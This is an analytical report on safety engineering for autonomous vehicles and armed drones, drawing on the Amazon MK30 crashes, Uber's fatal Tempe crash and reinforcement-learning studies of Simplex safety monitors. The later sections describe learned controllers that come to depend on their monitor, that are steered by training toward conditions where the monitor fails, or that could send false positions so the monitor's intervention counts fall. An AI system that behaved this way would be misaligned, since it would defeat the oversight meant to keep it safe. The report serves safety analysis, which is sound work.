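One loss in 500 flights is still a lot. The vote gives little protection here because the bad lidar update has already supplied one of the two votes needed to stop the motors. A stricter rule would stop them only when both switches are closed, regardless of the lidar reading. The risk would fall to one in a million, and no lidar update could raise it. But if each switch failed to close on 1 per cent of landings, the propellers would keep spinning after about 2 per cent of landings while staff waited to approach the drone, a problem an operator would notice every week.

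Air pressure could also provide independent evidence. It is about 0.8 per cent lower at 66 m than on the ground. A pressure sensor cannot reliably distinguish a landed drone from one hovering at 1 m, but it can easily distinguish 66 m from zero. A small fixed component could use the sensor to block any motor stop more than 20 m above the launch pad, which would have prevented both shutdowns. It would also keep the motors running after an emergency landing on a hill 30 m higher than the pad, so someone would have to decide whether that error is worse than a shutdown in flight.

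### Why the other protections did not help

Amazon says that the MK30's flight-critical systems are redundant, so that no single point of failure can cause a loss of control. A separate computer monitors the main flight control program and can hand over to a backup controller, much as in the Simplex architecture. Before the drone entered service, Amazon flew it more than 6,300 times and sprayed it with water to prepare it for light rain.

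These safeguards did not prevent the crashes. Amazon has not explained why, but a likely reason is that the monitoring computer used the same false height as the program it was checking. If so, both computers would have treated stopping the motors as correct. Without a second source of data, a second computer can catch calculation errors but not a false measurement. The earlier flights tested the drone without this update, so they could not have revealed the problem.

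Both drones had the new software and flew in the same conditions, so having more than one gave no protection. A military that sends one update to 1,000 drones takes the same risk on a larger scale.

### Why Amazon removed the switches

Amazon has not given a reason for removing the switches, and Bloomberg calls it unclear. The article offers three possible explanations.

The first possible reason for the removal is to save cost and weight. Engineers often remove parts they consider redundant when a research project becomes a product. This would fit the MK30's other changes, since it flies about twice as far as its predecessor, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2025). But this is a general remark about engineering, and no one in the article says it happened here. A backup sensor that has agreed with the main one on thousands of flights can also look redundant, even though its purpose is to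 help on the rare flight when the two disagree.

Amazon may also have removed the sensor because it was confident in its software. Technology companies have come to expect algorithms that use camera and sensor data to be cheaper and more reliable than older methods, and Amazon had worked for years on such systems for its shops and warehouses. This too is background about the industry rather than evidence about the decision.

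The explanation with the most direct support, suggested by one of Bloomberg's sources, is that Amazon changed how the drone delivers packages. Amazon designed the MK27 to be able to land in customers' gardens. The MK30 drops packages from about 13 feet. It normally touches the ground only at its base, according to a document from the Federal Aviation Administration, which approves the drone's operations. A drone that no longer lands on lawns has less need for a sensor that handles uneven ground, which could explain why the switches seemed unnecessary. But a false touchdown was still a danger because the drone has to stop its motors at the end of every flight, and the first drone crashed while returning to its own flat pad.

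All of these motives could have played a part. If cost or weight was the deciding factor, the MK30 would be an example of Amazon giving up an independent protection for performance, but the public evidence doesn't establish that.

### Amazon's reply

Amazon spokesperson Kate Kudrna called Bloomberg's reporting "misleading" and said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident. According to Kudrna, Amazon had found ways to replicate the removed sensors, the MK30 was safer and more reliable than earlier models, and regulators had reviewed and validated the design.

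Kudrna has a point, because nobody has flown an MK30 with squat switches under the same conditions. The switches might have been faulty, or Amazon might have rewritten the vote for the new model. The MK30 could also be safer than the MK27 overall even if it is worse at this one task. Still, if the vote worked as Bloomberg's source described, a false lidar reading alone could not have stopped the motors, so working switches under the old rule would probably have prevented both crashes.

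The statement about replicating the sensors would be more convincing if it included a date. Either the replacement was already on the drones in December and failed twice, or Amazon added it after the drones had crashed without an equivalent of the switches.

### Changes after the crashes

Amazon kept delivering to customers for a month after the crashes, then paused on 17 January 2025 to change the drone's software. FLYING reports that the crashed drones were testing a software upgrade, so the customer fleet may not have had the faulty version. If so, tests at the range caught the error before it could endanger the public.

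Amazon's explanation of the pause changed slightly. In January it told Chain Store Age that the Pendleton accident was "not the primary reason", which left open the possibility that it was a lesser one. In April a spokesperson told Digital Commerce 360 that the pause was "unrelated to any test incidents". Amazon attributed the pause to dust, which flights near Phoenix had shown could, in rare cases, cause false readings from an altitude sensor. The company said this had caused no safety problems in flight. Dust and rain exposed a similar weakness, whatever prompted the pause.

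The FAA approved the changes, including those to how the drone senses its height, on 12 March, and deliveries resumed about three weeks later. Kudrna said that the drone now uses several sensor inputs and that this eliminates the possibility of a false lidar reading causing an accident, but declined to describe how. That is a strong claim about an undisclosed design. Using several inputs helps only if the same conditions do not cause errors in all of them, and fog or dust can affect a camera as well as a lidar. If updatable software combines the inputs, a later update could again give the lidar too much weight.

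The MK30's other reported accidents had different causes. In February 2025, before the FAA approved the changes, an MK30 at Pendleton descended to avoid another drone, hit a cart and came to rest on the ground. It then made an unplanned climb, began to oscillate and crashed. The NTSB blamed the failure to stay clear of the cart and did not explain the climb. The accident shows that motors that keep running after a landing are also dangerous.

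In October 2025, two MK30s hit the same crane in Arizona, and in November one clipped an internet cable in Texas. *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable* (Betz, 2026) reports that a year later another hit power lines and a garage near Detroit. None of these accounts describes a drone shutting down in midair because it wrongly detected the ground. That is a mildly encouraging sign for the new altitude sensing, but Amazon has not published enough about its number of flights to show how rare the error now is.

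### What carries over to weapons

Stopping the motors is harmless on the pad but destroys the drone at 66 m. The command is the same in both places, so its safety depends entirely on the evidence about where the drone is. At least one piece of evidence required before such an action should come from a source that the updated software cannot influence.

Arming a warhead is such an action, but the dangerous error is the opposite one. A false reading of zero height brought down Amazon's drones, whereas a false reading of 66 m could make an arming controller treat a drone in the back of a truck as one in flight, if the controller relied on updated software for its height. A landing switch would be only a partial remedy. It could prevent arming on the ground, but it could not show that the drone was flying, because it opens when a soldier picks the drone up as well as when the drone takes off.

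The comparison is limited because the MK30 carried no warhead, nobody was trying to deceive its sensors, and its makers could wait three months for a corrected version. A unit at war might have to choose between flying with a doubtful update and not flying.

The case also shows that checking each update separately can miss a danger. The update seems to have been dangerous only because of a hardware decision Amazon had made when it designed the MK30. A reviewer who compared the new lidar software with the old would have found no change to the landing logic or the motors. The reviewer would have had to know that the switches were gone, and what they used to prevent, to see the danger.

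## Uber's test car and its disabled factory emergency brake

Unlike Amazon, which left the landing switches out of its new drone, Uber kept an independent safety system in its self-driving test cars, but turned it off whenever its own software was driving. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these cars, a modified Volvo XC90, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a crash with a self-driving car. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report by the NTSB, which later investigated Amazon's drone crashes.

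### Two braking systems in one car

Volvo sold the XC90 with a collision avoidance system called City Safety. It used radar and a camera to warn the driver of a collision ahead, and braked if the driver didn't react. The version on this car could also detect pedestrians and cyclists, and was meant to protect them at speeds of up to 43 mph.

Uber added a lidar, eight radars, eleven cameras and software that did all the driving on routes the company had mapped. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

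City Safety worked normally when the operator drove and turned off automatically when Uber's software took control. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Volvo gave Uber the access it needed to arrange this. City Safety had its own sensors and logic, but it failed Anderson's requirement that no program may bypass the kernel, because engaging Uber's software disabled it.

Both companies told investigators that the two systems were incompatible, for two reasons. The systems' radars used the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misread the other's signals, and the module that controls the brakes had no rule for ranking two braking commands that arrived together. According to Streetsblog, Uber officials also said that Volvo had designed the car for a human driver and that Uber could not, at the time, build its system on top of the car's automatic brakes.

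Designers usually remove a hidden dependency by giving the safety kernel its own sensor, but Uber switched off the car's factory safety system partly because its separate radar could cause interference. Sensors that only receive, such as cameras and pressure sensors, don't interfere with each other this way.

### One second without braking

Uber's software could brake by itself, but its engineers had restricted its braking in emergencies. They defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. When the software detected one, it withheld braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. During that second, the software checked the hazard again and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. The software did not alert the operator when the second began.

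If the danger remained and braking within the limits could still prevent the collision, the car then braked as hard as the limits allowed. If such braking could not prevent the collision, the car sounded an alert and slowed down gradually, although hard braking would have made the impact less severe.

Uber's reason was false alarms. Former engineers told Business Insider that the software sometimes mistook the shadows of tree branches for moving objects and stopped the car, which Uber denied. Needless hard braking is also dangerous. Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind, though the NTSB does not report how many of those followed sudden braking. The fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, so with one false emergency in every 100 trips, it would have braked hard needlessly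 about 500 times on that route.

Early coverage often confused this delay with the decision to turn off City Safety. The NTSB's preliminary report, quoted by Connecticut Public (2018), gave Uber's reason for not enabling emergency braking as "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". That reason fits the delay, whereas the final report gives interference as the reason for turning off City Safety.

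### The last six seconds

According to data that Uber's system recorded, the car was travelling at about 44 mph (20 m/s) when its radar first detected Herzberg.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Classification and predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle, not in the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Unknown object, not moving | None |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object, either still or moving along the next lane | None |
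| 2.6 to 2.5 | 45 mph | Bicycle, first still, then moving along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Can no longer steer around it; one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Delay ends; alert sounds and gradual slowdown is planned |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | | Operator takes the wheel |

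The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Uber's software took 4.4 seconds to get from detecting an object to recognising an emergency. Whenever it changed its classification, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could not tell that the object was steadily crossing the road. Its designers had also not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The software mistook Herzberg for things that posed no danger, such as a vehicle in another lane. 4brad's *Early leaks and reports on Uber weren't too long on the truth* points out that the NTSB's findings did not support an early leak, which said Uber had tuned the software too far towards ignoring harmless objects such as plastic bags. Worry about false alarms explains only the last second, not the 4.4 seconds before it.

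By then, stopping short of Herzberg would have required braking at 8 to 9 m/s², which was more than Uber's limit and about the most the road surface allowed. To show how much that second mattered, the next table roughly estimates, from the recorded speeds, what earlier braking could have achieved. The estimates ignore some gentle slowing for a planned turn, so the true speeds might have been a few mph lower.

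| Response from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| No delay, braking builds up at 5 m/s³ to 7 m/s² | About 35 mph |
| No delay, braking builds up at 20 m/s³ to 7 m/s² | About 25 mph |

UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Uber Self-Driving Car That Struck, Killed Pedestrian Wasn't Set to Stop* quotes an engineer who similarly estimated that the car could have slowed to 24 mph. Removing only the delay would have helped just a little, because the limit on how quickly braking could increase would still have used most of the remaining time. The delay and the limit each made the car react more mildly to false alarms, but together they left it with almost no response in a real emergency.

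### What Volvo's system might have done

Volvo simulated the crash 20 times with City Safety switched on, varying Herzberg's walking speed and angle because the videos didn't show either precisely. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began braking 1.4 seconds before it. Even when the driver didn't react, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 simulations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

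These results are probably somewhat optimistic. Volvo had an interest in the outcome, and its model assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The car was also travelling slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which City Safety was meant to protect pedestrians. According to the NTSB, the system could slow the car by at most 28 mph to protect a pedestrian, which would leave it travelling at about 15 mph rather than less than 10.

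Physical tests support the general result. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle testing centre, sent a standard 2017 XC90 at the speed of the Tempe crash towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. City Safety would therefore very likely have made the crash less severe, and may well have prevented it.

In the simulation, City Safety began braking only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency, so it did better mainly because it braked at once.

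### What the investigators concluded about Uber

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. She was streaming a television show on her phone and had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. An attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond.

The investigators also blamed Uber's poor safety culture. The self-driving unit had over 1,000 employees but no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was safety. It recorded its operators on camera but rarely checked the recordings. About five months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

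Turning off City Safety, delaying the emergency response and removing the second operator all made the car depend more on the remaining operator, so no protection was left when that operator looked away. The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of safety by turning off City Safety without fully replacing it, and that Uber's own system was in some respects worse at avoiding collisions. Turning off City Safety broke no federal vehicle standard, because none required automatic emergency braking. By contrast, a US fuze board would have to review any comparable change to an arming controller.

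Uber's managers had warnings about the software before the crash. In March 2017, leaked documents showed that people had to take over from it much more often than in rival programmes, according to Fortune (2018). Efrati reports in *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster* that a manager told the unit's top executives five days before the crash that the software was dangerous.

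### Did the demand for a smooth ride play a part?

Business Insider reported that the unit's leaders were preparing a demonstration ride for Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, and feared that he might close the project. In November 2017, a product document set a target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride for a big year-end demonstration. Two days later, several engineers wrote that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard on its own. A few weeks later, they restored more of its ability to swerve, but not its ability to brake hard.

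Matousek and Bort report in *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term* that employees and documents indicated a wish to impress Khosrowshahi was part of the motive. The timing makes this plausible. But the engineers wrote in their email that sudden manoeuvres were risky if the operator did not take over and other drivers were not paying attention, which was a reasonable safety concern with such immature software. Both motives favoured the same decision, so the engineers could have believed their safety argument while their managers welcomed it for the smoother ride.

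None of this explains why Uber turned off City Safety. The documented reason is still interference. Some employees also described bonuses for reaching milestones quickly. Uber said only a few people had received them and that it had since ended them.

### How both systems came to run together

Uber returned to public roads on 20 December 2018, nine months after the crash, with City Safety switched on while its own software drove. It had made the two systems compatible by moving its radars to another frequency and working with Volvo on rules for which system has priority when both command the car to brake.

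The NTSB reports that whether Uber's system or City Safety takes priority depends on the circumstances, but it doesn't say which component sets the priority. If Uber's frequently changed software does, an update could still let Uber's system override City Safety.

Uber also removed the one-second delay, in stages. The car now braked hard even when braking could only make a crash less severe, and braking could build up four times as fast. The software kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and accounted for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The engineers already knew this case, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would handle unfamiliar ones.

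Uber put two people back in each car, added a camera that detected when the driver looked away, and set up a separate safety department. It also banned features from public roads until they passed tests on a closed track, according to Business Insider.

Uber saw no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, but it was testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. At that speed, a car needs less than a third of the distance to stop that it needs at 45 mph. The result shows that both systems could run together at low speed, but not that Uber had solved the false alarm problem at the speed of the Tempe crash.

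### Two controllers and one set of motors

A drone can have the same conflict as Uber's car if a boundary monitor and the guidance software both send commands to the flight controller. Braking is an easy case, because the two commands differ only in strength. If u is the braking that the driving software wants and s is what the safety system wants, a simple rule is

braking = max(u, s)

The driving software can then add braking but never cancel it. Steering has no such rule, because if the guidance software commands a left turn and the boundary monitor commands a right turn, averaging the two could send the drone straight across the boundary. One of them must have complete control, as in Simplex, and the switch between them must be outside the software that gets updated.

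An arming controller largely avoids this conflict because it only allows or blocks actions that something else requests. Developers therefore have less technical reason to disable an arming limit than a flight limit.

A team that tests new guidance software every day also loses time whenever a false alarm interrupts a flight, and the same team may be able to turn the monitor off. Uber's case suggests that the team could do so for sound engineering reasons and still leave the vehicle unprotected.

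The comparison is limited because Uber had a trained person in the car whose job was to take over, which made it easier to justify switching off a safety system. A jammed drone has nobody in that role. Uber, like Amazon, could also wait for a fix, but a drone unit that finds a similar conflict between systems during a war may have no option except to switch the safety system off.

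## Experiments on learned controllers that work under a safety monitor

Uber's engineers knowingly turned off City Safety, but a monitor can also lose much of its value without anyone deciding to weaken it or changing its code. If developers train new guidance software while the monitor is running, the software may come to rely on the monitor's corrections.

The risk arises with reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial and error, usually in a simulator. A program scores the results of the controller's actions with a number called a reward, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely.

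### The 2022 ablation study

*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) examines whether controllers come to depend on a monitor. The researchers trained 880 controllers. They trained ten for each combination of task, monitor and training method because chance has a large effect on the result. They then tested every controller with the monitor on and with it off.

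One task was to keep a pendulum upright. The other two were to dock a spacecraft, in two dimensions or in three. The spacecraft started 100 to 150 m from its target and had to come within 20 m at less than 0.2 m/s. On the way, the monitor enforced a speed limit that fell with the distance d in metres:

v ≤ 0.2 + 0.00205d

At 100 m, the limit is about 0.4 m/s.

Some monitors switched to a backup controller at the last moment, as in Simplex, while others corrected the command as little as possible. Each kind came in two versions, one that used limits computed in advance and one that simulated the backup manoeuvre during the run. In some training runs, the researchers deducted a small penalty from the reward whenever the monitor intervened.

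The table gives average results for two-dimensional docking with PPO, a common training method. The last two columns are calculated from the reported averages.

| Monitor | Penalty in training | Docked, monitor on | Docked, monitor off | Steps with an intervention, monitor on | Steps over a limit, monitor off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching, precomputed | No | 85% | 83% | 69% | 67% |
| Switching, precomputed | Yes | 88% | 89% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
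| Switching, simulated | No | 92% | 34% | 28% | 84% |
| Switching, simulated | Yes | 73% | 46% | 18% | 36% |
| Correcting, precomputed | No | 96% | 23% | 88% | 92% |
| Correcting, precomputed | Yes | 93% | 80% | 39% | 39% |
| Correcting, simulated | No | 96% | 19% | 88% | 93% |
| Correcting, simulated | Yes | 95% | 77% | 41% | 43% |

The controllers in the first row have reassuring docking rates, but the monitor was overriding them for more than two thirds of each run, and without it they were speeding for about as long. With that monitor, the penalty almost eliminated both problems. The penalty also doubled the length of the average run, from 349 steps to 710, so a team under pressure to shorten runs would have a reason to leave it out.

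With the other monitors, the penalty reduced the controllers' dependence on the monitor but did not remove it. The results also varied by task. In three-dimensional docking with a simulating, switching monitor, penalised controllers did as well without the monitor as with it, but in two-dimensional docking with the same type of monitor, performance fell from 73 to 46 per cent when the monitor was removed. On the pendulum, PPO controllers showed no dependence with or without the penalty.

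Controllers that Hamilton and colleagues trained in the same way still differed depending on the random numbers used in training, and the researchers call it a matter of chance whether a controller becomes dependent on its monitor. So if one release of a frequently updated drone's software flies well without the monitor, that is weak evidence that the next one will, even if developers train both the same way.

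### What newer work adds

The 2022 tasks were simple and involved one vehicle at a time. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, November 2026) describes a harder test. Three simulated robots had to cross an area with four obstacles while a safety monitor called a filter corrected any unsafe command. When the researchers trained the robots with a standard method and then removed the filter, the robots collided in 98.3 per cent of runs.

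Gadipudi and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that the filter turns many different commands into the same safe one. Suppose a drone is close to a boundary and the controller commands 5, 10 or 30 m/s towards it. If the filter replaces all three with a stop, they earn the same reward, so the controller can't learn from the reward that 30 m/s is worse. The second is that the filter keeps the robots away from near-collisions, so the controller gets no practice at getting out of one.

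Penalising the safety filter's interventions did not reliably prevent collisions once the filter was removed. The researchers tested an earlier method that combines such a penalty with a reward for keeping clear of limits. It worked fairly well with one robot, which collided in at most 4 per cent of runs without the filter. With three robots and four obstacles, in the version where robots have momentum, the robots collided in 44 to 67 per cent of runs and reached only about 12 per cent of their goals.

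Their own remedy trains the controller only on commands that the robots actually carried out. It then runs the filter on invented near-collisions and trains the controller to copy the filter's outputs. Robots that sensed only their surroundings had no collisions in 1,800 simulated runs. In 17 of 18 flights with small quadrotors, every drone reached its goal without contact. But with 16 simulated robots instead of the three used in training, 7 per cent of runs had a collision.

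They also proved a bound for robots whose speed responds at once to a command. Let h be the safety margin, α the filter's setting for how fast the margin may shrink, and ν the most by which the controller ever exceeds that rate. A robot that starts within its margin then always has

h ≥ −ν / α

With ν = 0.1 m/s and α = 2 per second, the robot can cut into its margin by at most 5 cm, however long it runs. The researchers want to do without the filter, but on an armed drone the same training would be more useful for making the kernel act rarely than for replacing it.

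There is a serious argument that a controller's dependence on its safety filter does not matter if the filter always stays on. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training under a perfect filter, one that prevents every violation and interferes no more than necessary, does not reduce long-run performance. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and in service so that the controller learns to avoid needless overrides. Dependence can also fall during training. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), the filter made fewer corrections to a simulated drifting car as training went on.

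The proof assumes a perfect filter, but real filters are approximations. *FAITH* (2026) has a similar result for perfect filters and warns that the result is not guaranteed to hold for its learned filter. A drone's monitor may use the wrong stopping distance or rely on a jammed position sensor, and the crew may switch the monitor off.

### A last resort in constant use

If a learned controller depends on its safety monitor, the monitor has to be more reliable because it must act more often. If the monitor has to act λ times per flight hour and fails with probability q each time, the drone breaks a limit λq times per hour. Suppose q is 1 in 10,000. Guidance software that needs the monitor once in 100 hours would break a limit once in a million hours. With the same monitor, software that needs it ten times an hour would break a limit once in 1,000 hours. To restore the original level of safety,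 engineers would have to make the monitor 1,000 times more reliable.

Training could also raise q. If the monitor fails in some conditions, such as a crosswind its designers did not allow for, and flying in those conditions saves time, those flights earn more reward unless the reward also penalises the safety violation. Training would then steer the drone towards those conditions.

The backup controller's designers meant it to take over only occasionally. If it flies the drone for two thirds of a mission, the mission's success depends on it, and developers have a constant reason to make it faster and more complicated, which would make it harder to test.

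An arming controller faces a milder version of this problem. If it always blocks early requests and training never penalises them, the guidance software may learn to request arming from take-off onwards. Attacks would still look normal, but the arming controller would then be the only thing preventing the warhead from arming beside the crew.

### What the monitor costs

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) describe two machines they built in which a neural network shares a processor with its monitor and backup controller. A layer of software called a hypervisor isolates the network from the monitor and backup controller.

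The first machine balances a pendulum on a rotating arm. The safe side runs on one of four processor cores, and the network uses the other three. A full cycle, including the network's calculation and the messages in both directions, took up to 3.98 ms of the 4 ms available, although the network had only 769 parameters. If the network's output arrives late, the backup takes over, so a larger network would reduce performance before it reduced safety. The researchers note that the monitor should predict the pendulum's next state. They left this out, partly because of the tight timing, and relied on a cautious estimate of which states the backup could recover from.

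The second machine is a rover that drives along a corridor. Its safe side needed two cores. As the rover approaches an obstacle, the safe side caps its speed at 1.5 m/s, lowers the cap to 1 m/s, and finally stops the rover until a person allows it to continue. The rover passed its tests, including one in which a simulated attacker doubled the speeds that the network could command.

However, the researchers deliberately made the safety zones at the sides smaller, because wider ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor 2 m wide. They justified this partly by noting that the network could not normally command more than 1 m/s. The smaller zones therefore have a hidden dependency on the network's software, since a new version could raise that speed. Nesti and colleagues did not time the rover with and without its monitor, but they report that dividing up the ports and getting the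 two sides to communicate took considerable extra work.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) measured lost speed directly in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, using a simulated delivery robot that had to stay within 1 m of its path. The backup controller could drive at no more than 0.5 m/s, and it kept control for 12.45 s after every takeover.

| Track and controller | Mean speed | Largest deviation |
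|---|---|---|
| Square track, learned controller alone | 0.730 m/s | 1.375 m |
| Square track, with monitor and backup | 0.492 m/s | 0.708 m |
| Square track, backup alone | 0.490 m/s | 0.539 m |
| Curved track, learned controller alone | 0.544 m/s | 0.227 m |
| Curved track, with monitor and backup | 0.543 m/s | 0.192 m |

On the gentle curves, the monitor barely slowed the robot. On the square track, it kept the robot within its limit but reduced the speed by a third, to practically the speed of the backup alone, so the learned controller contributed almost nothing. The long takeover explains much of this. In 12.45 s at 0.5 m/s, the robot covers about 6 m, and the straight stretches between the sharp corners were only 7.5 to 10 m long.

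A better backup controller would have avoided some of that loss. A more refined conventional controller drove the same track at 0.949 m/s and strayed at most 0.734 m. Jäger and colleagues also tested a learned controller whose training they had stopped early. The monitor cut the controller's largest deviation on the square track from 2.753 to 0.936 m. This was within the limit but exceeded the 0.681 m their analysis had predicted, because the analysis had not covered such sharp corners.

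The monitor's computation time can also grow with the number of vehicles. Gadipudi and colleagues used one central filter to check a whole group of robots. Its calculation took 0.3 ms for three robots but 16.9 ms for twenty, a third of the time between commands. Drones that attack together would face the same problem if one monitor had to keep them all apart.

### Letting the learned side help the safety layer

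Designers could reduce needless interventions by giving the monitor more information. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, including Lui Sha, one of the inventors of Simplex, propose this for self-driving cars in *Synergistic Simplex* (2026).

The experiments build on an earlier design in which a simple lidar program checks for obstacles that the learned perception has missed. Geometry guarantees that the program detects any obstacle at distance x that is at least kx + b tall, where k and b depend on the sensor and the program. When the program finds a missed obstacle, it brakes the car to a stop. But it has no information about where the lanes are, so it also brakes for objects beside the road that the car would have passed safely.

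In the new design, the safety layer and the learned side exchange information. The safety layer receives lane positions from the learned side and brakes only for obstacles in the car's own lane. For obstacles in the next lane, it only releases the throttle. The safety layer also sends the learned side information about obstacles, so that the learned side can plan a new route before the safety layer has to brake.

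The researchers tested the first link in a simulator. They ran each design ten times, with an obstacle that the learned controller could not detect.

| Design | Collided, obstacle in lane | Finished, obstacle in next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned driving alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Earlier safety layer | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Safety layer with lane information | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

They tested the second link in another simulator. The car planned a way around an unseen obstacle in its lane and finished in 29 of 39 runs.

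Safety standards normally forbid a safety layer from using unverified learned output. Bansal and colleagues argue that lane detection is a justified exception. A car that misjudges its lane is dangerous anyway, so a safety case must already assume correct lanes, just as it assumes working brakes. They also require that lane detection and obstacle detection not feed into each other. They prove that, under these conditions, a failure of obstacle detection alone cannot cause a crash.

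The proof is correct, but it covers less than it may seem to. Suppose both detectors fail. Let a be the chance that the lane error causes a crash by itself, b the chance that the missed obstacle would cause one without a safety layer, and c the chance that the lane error misleads the safety layer. The chance of a crash is

- a with the earlier safety layer
- a + bc(1 − a) with lane information
- a + b(1 − a) with no safety layer

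With illustrative values of a = 0.1 and b = c = 0.9, these come to 10, 83 and 91 per cent. The paper calls the added risk marginal and says a lane fault creates no new kind of failure. Yet the earlier design would have braked for an obstacle that the new one wrongly places in the next lane.

How much this matters depends on how often both detectors fail together. The definition of independence allows a shared source of error. In the experiment, one end-to-end driving model supplied both outputs, so a single bad update could make both wrong. The paper forbids the safety layer to take data directly from anything that feeds the obstacle detector, but a fault in a shared part could still reach the safety layer through the lane output. The tests did not cover this case because they assumed correct lanes, working sensors and stationary obstacles.

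Sending information from the safety layer to the learned controller is much safer than the reverse. The safety layer checks the new plan as strictly as the first and brakes if the plan fails, so its guarantee holds whatever the controller sends back, provided the layer stops waiting while there is still time to brake. A drone's kernel could likewise send its boundary to the guidance software, which could then plan a turn. If the kernel also used a position from that software to allow a smaller margin, it would be exposed to false data, which a partition does not stop. Even if information flowed only from the kernel, training could make the guidance software depend on the kernel to detect obstacles.

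### Counting interventions

A simple way to notice growing dependence on the monitor is to count its interventions per flight hour for each software release and treat a rise as a warning. In the first two rows of the docking table, the success rates with the monitor on (85 and 88 per cent) were too close to reveal the difference in dependence, but one group had 242 interventions per run and the other had about 1.

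A safety monitor can also become more active because the vehicle has changed. In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) trained controllers under a monitor and penalised them for every override. On a cart that balances a pole, the monitor was almost never active. When the researchers reduced the mass by 30 per cent without retraining, it was active 13.91 per cent of the time. Its activity also rose with stronger outside disturbances, so a rise after an update could come from windier weather or a heavier payload. Engineers would have to compare releases in similar conditions.

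Small intervention counts also make releases hard to compare. Suppose the old release averaged 2 interventions per 100 flight hours and the new one has 6 in its first 100. If the underlying rate had not changed, 6 or more would occur by chance only about 1.7 per cent of the time, so the increase deserves attention. But 100 hours is 300 flights of 20 minutes, and a release that lasts two weeks may not fly that much. Developers could get an earlier answer by running both releases through the same simulated missions, once with the monitor and once without.

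The number of interventions also depends on the type of monitor. Hamilton and colleagues tested controllers trained with a penalty for breaking limits but no monitor. A correcting monitor intervened 135 times per run, although the same controllers exceeded a limit only about once without it. A high count can therefore mean that the monitor intervenes unnecessarily, and counts are comparable only if the monitor and its settings stay the same. The log should also record how long each intervention lasts, because a 12-second takeover matters more than a brief correction.

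A low count of interventions is weaker evidence than a high one. In a simulated quadrotor, Haroon and colleagues recorded no interventions, although their proof that the backup controller would stabilise the vehicle did not hold at the control rate they used. The drone had not needed its backup, so the count did not show whether the backup would have worked. The count can also fall because updated software always sends the monitor a position safely inside the boundary, wherever the drone actually is. The kernel should therefore keep the count itself, in memory that the guidance software cannot write to, and engineers should check a sudden fall as carefully as a rise.

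## Rules for re-testing a weapon after its software changes

Checking the safety kernel after every release takes time, so a team that has to deliver new guidance software within days may skip the check unless a rule requires it. For US weapons, the main rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which covers weapons that select their own targets and weapons that attack targets an operator has selected. When software changes, the directive requires tests to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded". It doesn't mention safety kernels or partitions, but a safety kernel is clearly a critical safety feature.

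### The directive's status in late 2026

The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered another update within 90 days, by 3 September, followed by a review every year. No revised text appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 edition is the latest known version.

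### What a software change triggers

The duty to re-test begins after initial operational testing, which tries out the weapon in realistic conditions. From then on, testers must check changed software with the best methods the department has, using automated tools and simulation wherever feasible. This is regression testing, although the directive doesn't use the term. Testers repeat tests the system has already passed to find out whether a change has broken something.

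The tests must also identify new operating states. A drone might have three states: searching, locked on and attacking. If an update adds a fourth, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can order separate tests of it. If an update changes which state can follow which, for example by letting the drone attack without first locking on, the whole weapon may need operational testing again.

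This works better for ordinary code than for a trained network. Retraining can change the point at which a drone registers that it has locked on, without changing the list of states or the permitted steps between them. The general duty to test would still apply, but a reviewer would not see the change in the list of states.

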